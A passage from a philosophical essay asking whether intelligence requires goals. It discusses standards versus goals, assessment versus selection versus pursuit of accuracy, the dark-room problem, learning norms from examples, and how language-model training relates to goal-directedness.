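They also require only quite weak motivation. They allow that "an uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent, and they regard the ability to create new goals as a human trait rather than a part of intelligence. In their main example, a person tells a language model to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline, and the model looks for work it can sell online. They consider even survival to be just a long and difficult goal. Their account excludes the pure predictor, but it doesn't require an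 intelligent system to have any goals except those that people give it.

### The argument from standards

A better argument against intelligence without goals has three premises:

- An intelligent system has to make the right distinctions, or describe things at a relevant level, and not merely make a great many distinctions.
- Distinctions are right and levels are relevant only by some standard.
- Only goals supply standards.

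The examples of the camera and the copying machine strongly suggest that an intelligent system needs to make the right distinctions. Pfister (2025) supports the link between standards and goals in *A Representationalist, Functionalist and Naturalistic Conception of Intelligence*. He holds that a world model is valuable for its potential to achieve the desired goals, and that a representation gets its meaning from a function that helps to achieve one. For example, a patch of pale water would mean a reef to a captain who wants to avoid running aground.

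But goals aren't the only source of standards, because beliefs can also be judged by whether they are true. A Weather Watcher that believes it is raining is wrong if the sun is shining, whatever weather it hopes for.

A defender of the argument can fairly reply that truth doesn't determine which distinctions are relevant, since there are endless truths about a piece of chalk. But selecting levels by how well they predict does rank distinctions by relevance. The ranking may serve a hare badly, if it puts the movement of the grass above the fox, but it is still a ranking. The claim that only goals supply standards is then true only if predicting well is itself a goal.

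Another problem is that the goal could belong to someone else. A tide table contains the right distinctions for sailors, who want to avoid running aground, but the table has no goals. Pfister says that the people who create an artificial agent specify its goals. Even if every standard came from somebody's goals, it wouldn't follow that an intelligent system must have goals of its own.

### Three ways of aiming at accuracy

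Saying that a weather-forecasting program "aims at accuracy" can mean three things. People may assess the program for accuracy by comparing its forecasts with the weather. They may select it for accuracy by keeping or adjusting programs according to how well they forecast. Or the program itself may pursue accuracy by acting in whatever way makes its forecasts accurate.

Something can be assessed even if it has no goal. A gardener can check a sundial against her watch and find it ten minutes slow, although the sundial has no goal of being accurate.

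Selection is a fact about a system's history, and it doesn't even guarantee accuracy. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right. A bookmaker who hires that person has selected her for accuracy, but she will still guess wrong on about half of future tosses. Selection produces accurate systems when the candidates differ in skill, but an accurate system can still lack goals, as a good barometer does.

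Selecting a program for accurate prediction does not necessarily give it the goal of accuracy, even on a theory that ties desire to learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Timothy Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. On this view, a creature could have desires even if it could neither move nor feel. Errors drive a predictor's learning during training, but a separate procedure usually measures them and adjusts the program, which need not represent its own accuracy.

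William James's test can detect pursuit. If a faulty weather station reports 60 degrees in January, a program that pursued accuracy would find a way round the problem, perhaps by relying on neighbouring stations or requesting a repair. Many programs discard impossible readings because a programmer wrote a rule for it. These programs show about as much pursuit as a thermostat does, and they can't deal with faults that nobody foresaw.

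Someone who pursues accuracy can also change the world to fit a prediction. For example, a fire-watcher who cared only about being right could predict a fire and then start it. A pure predictor can't do this, because its output doesn't affect what it predicts. So the reply that prediction is itself a goal is true of some systems, but a system can predict extremely well without having that goal.

### The dark-room problem

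A creature that pursued only accurate prediction would have a reason to find a dark, silent room and stay there, because almost nothing would happen and it would hardly ever be wrong. Animals don't live like this, and one that did would starve. Critics have raised this problem against the theory, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, that brains work to minimize surprise.

Suppose the creature's loss in a meadow is 3 bits per observation at first, and 1 bit once it has learned what to expect. In the dark room, its loss per observation is almost zero. The room has the lower loss however much the creature learns about the meadow.

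One answer is that surprise depends on what a creature expects, and living creatures expect to be fed. If the creature's model assigns hunger a probability of 1/1,000, each observation of being hungry adds about 10 bits of surprise, and the meadow soon becomes the less surprising place.

The arithmetic is correct, but an ordinary predictor that had been hungry for a week would learn to expect hunger. A creature that keeps expecting food and goes out to find some is trying to make the world match its expectation, instead of revising the expectation as we normally would a belief. It is treating being fed as a goal, even if the theory writes that goal as a probability.

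Friston and his colleagues have also argued that a creature that sought dark rooms could not exist. That may explain why we don't find such creatures in nature, but it doesn't explain why a machine built to minimize surprise would avoid dark rooms.

Another answer is for the creature to seek improvement in its predictions instead of accuracy, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for artificial learners. The creature can improve by 2 bits per observation in the meadow, but not at all in the dark room. It can't improve by watching random static either, because practice doesn't make static easier to predict. Seeking improvement gets the creature out of the room by giving it a different goal.

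A weather-forecasting program would be right nearly every time if it only had to forecast whether it will rain in the driest parts of the Atacama Desert, but it has no tendency to get itself moved there. This is good evidence that the program doesn't pursue accuracy, even though its makers select it for accuracy and its users judge it by how accurate it is.

### Norms from examples

Another possible source of standards is a record of what others have done. In a proposal called Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI), an intelligent system does in new situations the same thing as earlier examples of right action. It works rather like a common-law court, which decides new cases by following precedents. If A is the record of examples and B is a possible continuation, then

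P(B is right) = M(B | A)

M is the probability that Solomonoff's method of induction gives to B once it has seen A.

A letter puzzle of the kind used in Copycat, a program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell, shows how this works. If abc changes to abd, how should ijk change? "Replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet" and "replace the last letter with d" both fit the example, but the first gives ijl and the second gives ijd. If the first rule is 3 bits shorter, it gets eight times the weight, and with only these two rules ijl has an 8/9 probability of being right.

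This calculation includes no final goal. Supporters of the proposal see this as an advantage, because a system that follows examples would not pursue one aim at any cost. For instance, using up a whole planet to make paper clips would be a very unlikely continuation of anything in the record. The proposal also has an answer to the dark-room problem, which is that an animal leaves the room because its ancestors left places like it, while animals that stayed and starved passed on no examples.

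But something still has to determine which past actions count as right. For animals it is survival, so the proposal still relies on a standard, even though that standard selects the examples instead of appearing as a goal. The record will also contain mistakes, because an ancestor that ate rotten meat and happened to survive counts as an example of right action. Judges can overrule a bad precedent, but they do this by asking whether it was just or sensible, which is a standard beyond the precedents.

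A system that follows examples may also have goals in the ordinary sense. If its examples show animals finding ways round obstacles, it should find a way round a new one, and so pass James's test. The proposal also explicitly allows parts of a system to be goal-directed. It therefore gives a reason to think that intelligence doesn't require a fixed final goal, but not that it doesn't require goals at all.

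### Language models

A language model starts out close to a pure predictor. In the first stage of training, a program compares the model's probabilities for each next piece of text with the piece that actually follows, then adjusts the model to make its predictions more accurate. The text already exists, so the model's outputs cannot change it.

Predicting the moves in written records of chess games may require understanding goals that the predictor doesn't have. Knowing which moves are good helps in predicting a grandmaster's next move, and knowing which mistakes beginners make helps in predicting a beginner's. An ideal predictor would use both kinds of knowledge, and it would continue a badly played game with more bad moves. It would take account of what both players wanted without preferring that either win.

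Developers then train the model to complete tasks. In one common method, people judge which of several answers is better, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Ma and Narayanan treat this as supplying the ranking of good and bad that prediction lacks. If a model trained this way is given the beginner's position and told to win, it will normally look for the best move instead of the move a beginner would make.

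Some models seem to pursue tasks, which is different from only having been selected for completing them. For example, if a program the model wrote fails to run, the model can read the error message, change the program and try again. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that we are more inclined to see agency in a system that adapts robustly across a range of environments to achieve coherent goals. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents can have beliefs and desires on almost all the theories it considers.

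The strict goal account implies that a language model isn't intelligent after the first stage of training, however well it predicts, and becomes intelligent only when it learns to pursue tasks. This seems wrong if the later training mainly gets the model to use knowledge it already had. The account looks better if that training also produces new ability to reason, but only as an explanation of where the ability came from, because the model, like the astronomer, could need goals to acquire an ability without needing them to have it.

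### Inferring a goal and having one

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's visual puzzles, is a set of interactive environments. Players aren't told the goal and have to work it out by acting and watching what happens.

A language model that does well in these environments can often work out what counts as success and then achieve it. Its general aim of succeeding at whatever the environment requires could have come from its training and instructions, so doing well wouldn't show that it has a goal of its own.

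A system can infer a goal without sharing it. The observer that Orseau and colleagues designed inferred which balloon a triangle was heading for, though it did not have the goal of reaching a balloon itself. A pure predictor would score zero on ARC-AGI-3 because it never makes a move, but one could show it recordings of skilled players and measure how well it predicts their next moves. To predict them well in unfamiliar environments, it would probably have to infer what the players were trying to achieve.
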